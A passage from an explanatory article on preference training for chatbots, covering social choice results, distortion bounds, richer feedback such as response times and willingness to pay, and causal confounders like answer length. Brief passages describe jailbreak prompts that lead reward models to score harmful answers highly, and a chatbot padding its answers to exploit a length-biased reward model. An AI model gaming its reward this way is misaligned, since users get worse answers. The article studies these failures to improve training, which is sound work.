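| Answer | Utility for first group | Utility for second group | Average utility | Share of wins without the third answer | Share of wins with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 49.8% | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 50.2% | 55% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | – | 34% |

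The last column again counts an answer's comparison with itself as half a win. Neither group likes answer 3 best, but including it puts answer 1 ahead of answer 2, with fitted scores of about 1.24, 0.92 and 0 for the three answers. The fitted scores therefore violate independence, as the Borda count does.

How often each answer appears in the comparisons also matters. If the third answer is worth 4 to both groups, raising its share of the compared answers from 2% to 4% is enough to put answer 1 ahead of answer 2. A developer can therefore change what the chatbot learns to prefer by changing which answers people compare, even with unlimited data.

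Shirali and colleagues also looked for such reversals in real opinions. They used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, on a four-reply scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They divided people by party, estimated each group's utility for each reply from how often the group chose it, and simulated pairwise comparisons. The Borda ranking placed the third reply highest, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. Ranking by average utility placed "not at all likely" highest. A moderate change in how often each reply appeared in the comparisons also changed the Borda winner.

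This is weak evidence about chatbots because the participants were describing their own plans, not judging which reply would be best for everybody, and the utilities come from an assumed formula. Shirali and colleagues also chose this question to illustrate a disagreement, and they report that the two rankings agree for most questions. Changing the mix of comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, and its top choice for 136.

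A reward model can also merge different criteria even when nobody disagrees. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get a chatbot to give a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgments scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of these prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness judgments did so for 4%, and one trained on both did so for 25%. The labels didn't record which criterion people had used, so the combined model could give a harmful answer a high score for being helpful.

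### How much average utility the training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. If the distortion is 2, users could in the worst case get half the average utility they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same β and that utilities lie between 0 and 1.

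Their main result involves the number

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.53 when β = 5. It compares the slope of the logistic curve at zero with its average slope between a gain of 0 and a gain of 1. In other words, people with very weak preferences have about 2.53 times as much influence per unit of utility as people with the strongest possible preferences.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many answers. Suppose 19.9% of people get a utility of 1 from a special answer and 0 from every other answer. The remaining 80.1% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. With β = 5, every answer wins exactly half its comparisons against every other, so a method can only guess which answer is special. The special answer has an average utility of 0.199 and the others have 0.080, a ratio of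 2.48. The ratio approaches 2.53 as the majority's utility shrinks and the minority's share shrinks to keep the comparisons even.

If each person makes several comparisons, a sophisticated method could use patterns in individual people's choices to find the special answer. But the bound still holds for any method that rarely selects an answer that loses to all the others, and this includes the common methods.

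A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It replaces scores with a game in which two players each choose a probability for every answer. A player's payoff is how much more often her answers win than lose against the other player's. The chatbot learns the equilibrium strategy, a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. In Condorcet's cycle, it gives each of the three options a probability of one-third.

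The guarantee follows from a simple inequality. Let L be the slope of the logistic curve at zero, which is 1/4, and let ℓ be its average slope from 0 to β. If an answer is worth u to somebody and another answer is worth v, her chance of choosing the first exceeds one-half by at most β(Lu − ℓv). The equilibrium wins at least half its comparisons with the mixture that has the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over people and answers therefore gives

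0 ≤ L × (equilibrium's average utility) − ℓ × (best average utility).

So the best average utility is at most L/ℓ times what the equilibrium delivers, and L/ℓ equals D.

Standard preference training has worse guarantees, including when developers use direct preference optimisation. The table gives the bounds for β = 5.

| Setting | Standard preference training | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot may move any distance from its starting point | More than 2.53, at most 6.42 | 2.53 |
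| The chatbot must stay close to its starting point | Can grow exponentially with β | 2.53 |
| It must stay close, and the compared answers are not drawn independently | No upper limit | 2.53 |

The exponential growth comes from scores that depend mostly on comparisons with an answer the chatbot cannot use. Suppose almost all comparisons involve a common answer c, but the chatbot must stay close to a starting point that hardly ever produces c, so it has to choose between a and b. With β = 5, let 97% of people have utilities of 0.2 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, and let the other 3% have utilities of 0 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. Then b wins 3.6% of its comparisons with c and a wins only 3.2%, so the reward model scores b higher, even though the average utility of a is 0.194 and that of b is 0.03. If people compared a and b directly, a would win 71% of the time, but such comparisons are too rare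 to affect the scores much.

This case depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the chatbot starts out giving. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether standard training can do as badly when these answers match. All these figures are worst cases, and in an ordinary population both methods may come much closer to the best average utility. If people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite only 1% of the time, D is about 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

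### Different answers for different groups

These bounds assume that every user gets the same mixture of answers. A chatbot that has some information about its users can do better. In the grant example, suppose each answer is worth nothing to the people who prefer the other one. Average utility is then 0.15 if everybody gets x, 0.085 if everybody gets y, and 0.235 if each group gets the answer it prefers.

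*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) gives a method for limiting distortion within each group of users. The developer lists the groups in advance, such as low-income students and students who would be the first in their family to attend college. Training separately for each group would not work for a student who belongs to both, so the method learns one policy that depends on all of a user's groups. With enough data, each group's distortion is at most D, measured against the best single mixture of answers for that group. The method still needs only one comparison per person, and the amount of data it requires grows slowly with the number of groups, though small groups need more.

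Brodkey and colleagues tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

The method works best when the members of a group agree. If nearly all of them share a favourite answer that the chatbot is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues prove that D remains the best possible guarantee if group membership reveals nothing about preferences. The method also avoids some conflicts between people without measuring how strongly anybody feels, but that doesn't help when a chatbot needs one policy for everybody, such as which requests to refuse.

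### When everybody agrees

Training can go wrong even when everyone agrees which of two answers is better. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which score an answer by a fixed weighted sum of its features. It shows that fitting such a model to comparisons can violate Pareto, so that the answer everybody prefers gets the lower score.

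*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose an evaluator values an answer at half its score on the first feature plus its full score on the second.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

She prefers c to b. But suppose the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the others mainly in its first feature, so the best fit puts almost all the weight on that feature. The model then gives c a score of about −0.01 and b a score of 0, so it ranks b above c. Here we limited the weights directly, but disagreement among several evaluators can have a similar effect, because large weights make the model badly wrong about somebody's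 choices.

In their November 2026 paper, Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. An answer that is better on every principle can still get a lower score. More flexible reward models do not necessarily prevent this Pareto violation, which can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks whose parameters are limited. Linear models satisfy Pareto in an idealised setting where comparisons cover every direction of difference equally and the differences are the same size. Even then, a model may fail to reproduce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair.

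These results show that bad datasets exist for each type of reward model, but not that they are common. The restored guarantee suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing more carefully which answers people compare.

### How far Arrow's theorem applies

Arrow's theorem covers rules that turn complete rankings from a fixed group of people into a group ranking. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists several ways preference training differs from this setting. There are infinitely many possible prompts and answers, each evaluator sees only a few, and the evaluators may not represent the people who will use the chatbot. The reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared.

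If we set these differences aside and let the reward model give any answer any score, the scores always produce a complete and transitive ranking, and no single evaluator dictates it. Arrow's Pareto condition holds, because if everyone prefers x to y, each person is more likely to choose x than y over any third answer, so x wins more comparisons. Independence fails, as it did when the third answer reversed the order of the first two. Preference training therefore avoids Arrow's impossibility by giving up independence, as the Borda count does. If the reward model is less flexible, Pareto can fail too. Nash learning produces a mixture of answers instead of a ranking, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly.

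Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that democratic input into AI is untenable, because the conditions worth having depend on the decision. Independence may matter less for a chatbot than for an election, but when it fails, a developer's selection of answers can still influence the result.

Arrow's theorem is also not the main reason comparisons fail to reveal average utility. Shirali and colleagues use a version of it in one proof, but their dilution argument doesn't need it. Comparisons can fail even with only two options, where majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. Two answers were enough to make the mixed and unanimous populations indistinguishable, and two models were enough for Whitfill and Slocum's proof.

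## Feedback that records more than which answer won

In the grant example, 15% of users strongly prefer answer x, which mentions the grant, and 85% slightly prefer answer y, which doesn't. Their anonymous comparisons look like those of a population in which everybody slightly prefers y. Developers could tell the two populations apart if they recorded something besides the winner, such as who made each choice, how much it mattered or how long it took. What they can learn this way depends on an assumption about how people produce the extra data. Most tests so far are small or use simulated people.

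### Two labels from the same person

The smallest addition is a record of which labels came from the same person. If every user compared x and y twice, independently, 27% of the mixed population would choose x both times, and 22% of the unanimous one would. If p is one person's chance of choosing x, the share who choose it twice is the average of p². Subtracting the square of the average of p leaves the variance of p across people, which is about 0.05 in the mixed population and zero in the unanimous one.

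Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct direct preference optimisation. Let σ be the logistic curve, m the average difference between two answers' scores across people, and V the variance of that difference. Then

average chance of choosing x ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V,

where σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. Ordinary training leaves out the last term, as if everybody had the average preference. Nobody has to label the same pair twice in practice. With two labels per person on any pairs, a model can learn which choices tend to go together and estimate V from that.

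In a simulation with three equally common types of user, ordinary training favoured a compromise answer that scored lower on average than the best answers, which the corrected version favoured.

The correction would not change the ranking in the grant example, though. Disagreement pulls the share of wins towards 50%, so the correction moves the fitted scores further apart. Since x wins only 47% of comparisons, its score would end up slightly further below y's. The variance shows that some people have strong preferences, but it doesn't show which answer they favour.

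If a developer can get a label from every type of user on every pair, the average score difference becomes identifiable, and the developer can learn it by training only on the cases where all the types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a person chooses x over y are e raised to the difference between her scores for x and y. For a panel with one member of each type, these odds multiply, so among unanimous choices, the odds of x are e raised to the sum of the members' differences. Dividing that sum by the number of types gives the average.

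This wastes a lot of data. In the grant example, a representative panel of 20 has three people who gain 1.0 from x and 17 who lose 0.1. With β = 5, the sum is 5 × (3 − 1.7) = 6.5, so the odds are about 665 to 1 that a unanimous panel chose x, the right answer. But the panel would be unanimous only about once in 16 million comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any method that trains the chatbot directly on such labels can learn the right policy only if it discards every comparison on which the panel disagrees. The alternative, training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores, uses all the data but takes more computation and storage.

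A test of the unanimous-only method used Anthropic's dataset, with new labels from simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. Agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for a chatbot. Labels were drawn for each pair until the three users agreed, and the comparison doesn't account for the extra labels this required.

Some developers already collect linked labels by asking people to rank several answers. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons by one person, but they are not independent because a ranking can't contain a cycle. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rankings carry more information than single comparisons but are more work for annotators.

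### Asking the same question again

If one person compared the same two answers hundreds of times, choosing independently each time, we could use the share of times she chose each one to calculate the difference in their utility to her. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out the minimum number of repetitions needed to rank AI models by average utility across users and tasks. They assume that β is known and the same for everybody. The number of repetitions needed depends on Δ, the smallest gap in average utility between any two models.

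The obvious method estimates each user's utility difference on each task and averages the results. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, the method cuts off estimates at −1 and 1, which creates a bias. If the true difference is 1, errors can only lower the estimate, so averaging over more users doesn't remove them. The bias shrinks so slowly that the number of repetitions has to grow as 1/Δ².

Aiyer and Shao replace the estimate with one whose errors nearly cancel. If a model wins w of d comparisons, they estimate its advantage as

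(H(w) − H(d − w))/β, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k.

To see why this works, we can write the true advantage as an infinite sum. If p is the chance that the model wins, its advantage is

(1/β) × Σ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ)/k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The expected value of the estimate equals the first d terms of this sum. The remaining terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so the number of repetitions has to grow only as log(1/Δ).

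A logarithmic number of repetitions can still be large if people's choices are very reliable. The table applies the formula to the grant example, where β = 5 and the true average advantage of x is 0.065.

| Comparisons per person | Expected estimate of x's average advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.012 |
| 3 | −0.019 |
| 5 | −0.014 |
| 10 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.019 |

The estimate has the right sign only with at least ten comparisons per person, because people who need the grant choose x 99.3% of the time and 0.993ᵏ falls very slowly as k increases. In Aiyer and Shao's experiments β is 1, so nobody chooses an answer more than 73% of the time, and the later terms soon become negligible.

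Another of their methods uses fewer comparisons by stopping at random. If a model wins the first k comparisons in a row, the method adds 1/k to its estimated advantage, because the chance of such a run is pᵏ, as in the sum above. The method usually stops after one or two comparisons and gives extra weight to the later terms when it reaches them. The maximum number of comparisons still grows as log(1/Δ), but the average number stays constant.

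Under any method, the number of comparisons needed from each person grows at least logarithmically as the tolerated error shrinks. With d comparisons, the chance of any particular sequence of wins and losses is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. Two populations therefore produce the same data if their averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ match. But utility depends on ln(p/(1 − p)), which isn't a polynomial, so two such populations can still favour different models on average. The largest gap in average utility that can stay hidden this way shrinks exponentially with d.

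Aiyer and Shao calculated how many repetitions each method would need with unlimited users and tasks. The first three rows below use simulated users who disagree strongly. The last two use scores fitted to real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and compare two models' answers.

| Population | Smallest gap | Obvious method | New formula | Random stopping, on average |
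|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Simulated | 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.1 |
| Simulated | 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.2 |
| Arena scores, actual mix of prompts | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Arena scores, mix chosen to be difficult | 0.005 | 96 | 4 | 1.8 |

With the actual mix of prompts, a single comparison was enough for all three methods, so the worst cases may be uncommon. But Aiyer and Shao rescaled the scores and chose the average utilities themselves, so the result isn't direct evidence about Arena's users.

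Repetition also doesn't reduce the number of users and tasks a platform needs, which still grows as 1/Δ², so halving the gap requires about four times as many. Arena data are well suited to providing many users and tasks, but not repeated votes. One dataset from January 2024 has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and a user's votes may be on different tasks or pairs of models. Asking people to compare the same answers again might not help much, since they would probably remember what they chose.

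We could also keep single comparisons and assume more about how people disagree. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) estimates average utility this way, and Aiyer and Shao note that it relies on symmetry. If people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility. That assumption fails in the grant example.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

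Whitfill and Slocum asked people for the most they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse. They fitted a reward model so that the differences between its scores matched these amounts. The amounts measure differences in utility if every extra dollar adds the same utility, whichever answer a person gets. They prove that with enough such data, training always selects the model the developer prefers, which data on choices alone can't guarantee. The proof treats these amounts as the developer's own valuations.

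Five labellers made more than 25,000 judgements and said that naming an amount made each comparison take about 6–10% longer. The amounts look sensible in the two published examples. A labeller valued an explanation of common data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was the error message "#NAME?", but valued the better of two adequate explanations of "nuclear family" at only 0.13.

In the most direct test, labellers also chose between two whole models that differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts favoured the model the labeller preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. Training on amounts was right in 44 of these and training on choices in 16, counting either answer as right when the labeller was indifferent. The labeller was therefore indifferent in 12 of the 48 cases, and training on amounts was right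 in 32 of the other 36.

That is good evidence that the amounts contain information about people's priorities, but weaker evidence about the size of the benefit, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

They also trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on simulated preferences, using an existing reward model's scores as the true values. Training on score differences produced 50% more average reward than training on choices, and it did better after 2,000 steps than the other method did after 14,000. But the simulated strengths of preference were exact, so the experiment shows how useful this information would be if people could report it perfectly.

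With real labels the gains were much smaller.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts does better where the stakes are higher and worse on style, which fits the theory. But both models are close to chance at predicting which answer people preferred, and both lose to GPT-4 nearly every time. The results also depend heavily on how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the first row becomes 50% against 65%, and with a stronger one both methods score 34%.

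The labellers never had to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and actual willingness to pay didn't differ much, but that research wasn't about chatbot answers. Their dataset also mixes labels in money with labels relative to a reference improvement that has a value of 1. Each training example has only one labeller, and agreement was about 67% on a separate set that several people labelled.

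### Ratings and comparisons of the same things

A developer could ask people to score each answer from 1 to 5 instead of comparing answers. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both formats on the same items with the same people. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of Chinese painting, judged 150 paintings on overall quality and four specific qualities, such as composition. They rated every painting, rested for two days, and then compared pairs.

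| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 3,750 | 45,900 |
| Expert time | about 7 hours | about 108 hours |
| Agreement between experts' rankings (1 is perfect) | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 28.7% | 42.4% |

For the last row, Zhao and colleagues took the same pairs and checked which painting each expert had rated higher. Comparisons took 15 times as long as ratings in total, but they still produced more agreement than ratings when the number of judgements was equal. Some of the extra agreement could come from familiarity, because the experts had already seen every painting when they started comparing.

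The ratings agreed less partly because experts used the scale differently. All of them had studied reference paintings for each score before they started, but their average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. If different people rated different answers from a chatbot, an answer could get a high score because its rater was generous.

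Unlike comparisons, ratings can show whether something is good or bad in absolute terms. A set of fifty poor paintings could produce exactly the same comparisons as a set of fifty excellent ones, and an answer that beats every alternative to the same prompt might still be bad. Zhao and colleagues therefore used both kinds of data. They fixed the scale from 1 to 5 using paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, and used comparisons to determine the order. Two statistical methods then gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the ratings to fix the scale.

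This suggests a cheap compromise, in which a developer collects mostly comparisons and just enough ratings to set the scale. But it has been tried only on paintings, with experts who shared a detailed set of criteria.

### Ties and degrees of preference

Many comparison tools let people call a tie, but the Bradley–Terry model allows only wins and losses. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Chatbot Arena counts a tie as both a win and a loss. This hides the difference between a population in which nobody cares which answer they get and one in which half strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, because both produce equal numbers of wins and losses.

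Statisticians worked out how to include ties decades ago, and *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) summarises the main approaches. In a 1970 model by Roger Davidson, if x's score exceeds y's by s, the chances of a win for x, a tie and a win for y are in the ratio

e^(s/2) : ν : e^(−s/2),

where ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 1, the mixed population in the grant example calls a tie 29% of the time. A unanimous population with the same ratio of wins to losses does so 33% of the time. The lower figure shows that some people in the mixed population have strong preferences.

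To use this difference, a developer has to assume that everyone calls ties for the same reason and equally readily. But one of the experts who compared paintings never called a tie, while another did so in 25.7% of comparisons.

A finer scale records how much better the preferred answer is. Developers often choose by hand how to convert such labels into training signals. Meta, for example, experimented with adding 3 to the required score difference for "significantly better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead learn the boundaries between the labels from the data. They assume that a labeller perceives the score difference with some random error and picks the label for the interval that the perceived difference falls in. "About equal" is the middle interval, so the same model handles ties.

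They tested this on two datasets of real judgements with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". In one test, a reward model that used the levels made 282 errors, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. This is the clearest gain from richer labels on real judgements of chatbot answers, and many datasets already contain such labels. The advantage over simpler ways of using the same levels is less consistent. The best version of the new method had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 combinations of two benchmarks, two datasets and three base models.

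The model also learned something about strength. On new examples, it predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. When Afsharrad and colleagues instead fitted boundaries to existing reward models, the best came within one level only 49% of the time.

The boundaries are the same for every labeller and prompt, so the method can't distinguish a person who cares a lot from one who uses strong words. The scale also stops at "significantly better", so a labeller would presumably choose that both for an answer that removes a dangerous medical error and for one that is merely much clearer. Whitfill and Slocum prefer money for the related reason that a score of 5 out of 5 doesn't mean five times as good as 1 out of 5.

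### How long people take to choose

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate average utility from anonymous people who each make one choice. They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gradually gathers noisy evidence about two options and chooses when the balance of evidence reaches a threshold b in favour of one of them. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed v equal to her utility difference. The chance of choosing an option is then the same as in the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b, and her average decision time is

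(b/v) × tanh(bv),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as bv grows.

With b = 2.5, people who need the grant take 2.5 units of time on average and everybody else takes 6.1, so the two populations look different.

| | Mixed population | Unanimous population |
|---|---|---|
| Share who choose x | 47% | 47% |
| Average time of people who choose x | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Average time of people who choose y | 6.1 | 6.2 |

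The shorter times among people who choose x show that the strong preferences are on that side, which the variance alone could not show.

Echenique and colleagues found a formula that gives each response time a weight. The weight is positive if the person chose x and negative if she chose y, and its expected value is exactly her utility difference, so averaging over people gives the average utility difference. No formula that uses only the choice can do this, because the chance of choosing x is not proportional to utility. They also show how to estimate the threshold b from the response times, mainly the fastest ones. With unlimited data, distortion falls to 1, its best possible value, whereas choices alone cannot guarantee less than about 2.5 when β = 5.

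In simulations, the new method's error kept falling as the number of people grew, while an estimate from choices alone stopped improving. The test on real data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. Echenique and colleagues compared each estimate with the average of separate estimates for each person, using a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. The new method scored about 0.998 and choices alone scored 0.993 to 0.994, a small improvement on a task where choices already worked well.

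Recording response times would take almost no effort, but standard datasets for training chatbots don't include them. The theory also assumes that everybody has the same threshold. A cautious person takes longer than a hasty one with the same preference, so the method would treat her preference as weaker. The basic model also leaves out reading time, which could vary a lot between long answers. Speed, like reliability, can fail to show how much people care, because they can spot a spelling mistake as quickly as a dangerous error but care less about it.

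*ResponseRank* (2025) considers response times alongside agreement between annotators and ratings of preference strength. It finds evidence that these signals can improve reward models overall, but says measuring how well a model has learned preference strength remains an open problem.

### Choices between lotteries

A developer could also measure strength of preference with gambles, as economists do, without asking about money. Suppose an annotator values correcting a dangerous medical error at 100 and improving the style of another answer at 0.2. She should then be indifferent between getting the better style for certain and a 0.2% chance of the medical correction. The developer could use such choices to compare her preferences across prompts directly, provided she judges gambles by their expected utility.

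Whitfill and Slocum mention lottery choices only as an idea for future work. In the example, if the developer said 0.4% instead of 0.2%, the estimated value of better style would double relative to the medical correction, yet few people could reliably tell two such small chances apart. Questions about improvements of similar importance would be easier to answer. A developer could link several of them to compare a minor improvement with a major one, although the errors would add up.

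## Causal information about why an answer was preferred

Even a perfect measure of how strongly somebody prefers an answer doesn't show what she liked about it. This matters because a chatbot trained on her choices will write answers she has never seen.

Suppose every comparison in a developer's data pairs an accurate 300-word answer with an inaccurate 100-word one, and people choose the accurate answer 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two answers' scores must then differ by 2. A reward model could produce this difference by giving 2 points for accuracy or 1 point for every 100 words.

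| Answer | Appears in the comparisons | Score if accuracy counts | Score if length counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, 300 words | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| Inaccurate, 100 words | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Accurate, 100 words | No | 2 | 1 |
| Inaccurate, 800 words | No | 0 | 8 |

The two reward models fit the data equally well, and a million more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help choose between them. But a chatbot that learns from the length scores will do best by padding its answers. An inaccurate answer of 800 words scores 5 points higher than the accurate one of 300 words, so the reward model that scores length predicts that people will choose the inaccurate answer more than 99% of the time. If people care about accuracy instead, they will choose the inaccurate answer 12% of the time.

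Real data can come close to this. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared answers to 30 legal tasks. An AI model had written the answers at three intended levels of quality, and the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the answers people preferred were systematically longer but no safer.

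### Answers as treatments

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe preference labels using the terms of a drug trial. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, and the label is the outcome. Each evaluator has a potential label for every pair of answers she might have seen, but we observe only the labels for pairs she did see. To infer the others, we need two main assumptions.

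- No hidden common cause: nothing we have failed to record affects both which answers a person sees and which answers she prefers.
- Enough variation: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

If both hold, the share of people who choose an answer identifies the difference between the two scores, and we can interpret that difference causally. But almost every text is unique, so the requirement of enough variation cannot be met literally. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features, such as accuracy and length, determines the score. The data then need to contain only every combination of these features, but the table has no short, accurate answers.

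Hidden common causes are likely when people write their own prompts. Medical experts ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon and tend to like them. A reward model may learn that jargon improves answers to specialised questions, when it improves them for experts. A patient who asks about a rare disease would then get an answer she can't follow.

To test how much variation matters, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public dataset of answers rated for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined an answer's true value as a quarter of its truthfulness rating plus three-quarters of its instruction-following rating, and used these values to label which answer in each pair was preferred. They trained each reward model on the texts and labels of 15,000 pairs, without the ratings, and varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following from model to model.

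| Correlation in the training pairs | Correct on new pairs of the same kind | Correct on pairs where the features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who checked only new pairs of the same kind would hardly notice a problem. Conflicting pairs, in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better, reveal how much each feature matters, and they become rare as the correlation rises. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is

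1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is 50% when ρ is 0, about 30% when it is 0.6 and 14% when it is 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so this isn't an exotic case. Some of the gap has another source, since conflicting pairs are harder even at zero correlation, presumably because the two answers are closer in overall value.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's other experiment concerns a common cause. It uses Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, which cover different prompts, and simulated labels for what each kind of evaluator would have chosen on the other's prompts. They varied how often the prompt matched the evaluator's aim, then tested three reward models on mismatched cases, such as an evaluator who cares about helpfulness judging answers to a harmful request.

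| Training prompts that match the evaluator's aim | Ordinary model | Separate outputs for each aim | Separate outputs and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the evaluator's aim from the features that the reward model extracts, and the reward model is trained to make that prediction difficult. This discourages the reward model from relying on the type of prompt. The method helps when the training data include some mismatched examples. Without any, it does slightly worse than the ordinary model, and all three models are close to chance. The experiment also gives every model the evaluator's aim, which developers usually don't know.

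### Rewriting an answer and asking again

A developer can create the missing variation by intervening, for instance by rewriting an answer so that only its length changes and asking people to compare again. Yang and colleagues did something similar with their lawyers. They kept each excellent answer and had the AI model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 new judgements, each matched to one they had made before. The share of judgements favouring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

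If reversing the lengths changes nothing else, we can divide the lawyers' original preference into a part due to length, L, and a remainder, Q:

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7.

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the preference for excellent answers was associated with their length. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval for Q from 0.7 to 13.2. Yang and colleagues warn that the longer versions may contain more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer them.

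It is hard to change only one thing about a text, and Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how badly this can mislead. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked a language model to change only whether a review began with a vowel. The model corrected the typos too. One review's score on a reward model rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after rewriting, as if starting with a vowel had lowered its score by 2 points.

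Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the feature being tested. The second rewrite of the review begins with a vowel but has no typos, and it also scores −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the right answer, zero. In general, this works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and add to the score without altering the effect of the feature being tested.

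When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They think the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This doesn't contradict the lawyers' result, since lawyers are different evaluators. But the lawyers compared an original answer with a regenerated one without this correction, so any other change made by the regeneration counts as an effect of length.

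### Training on rewritten answers

The same technique can show where reward models and people respond differently. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time on average, and more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

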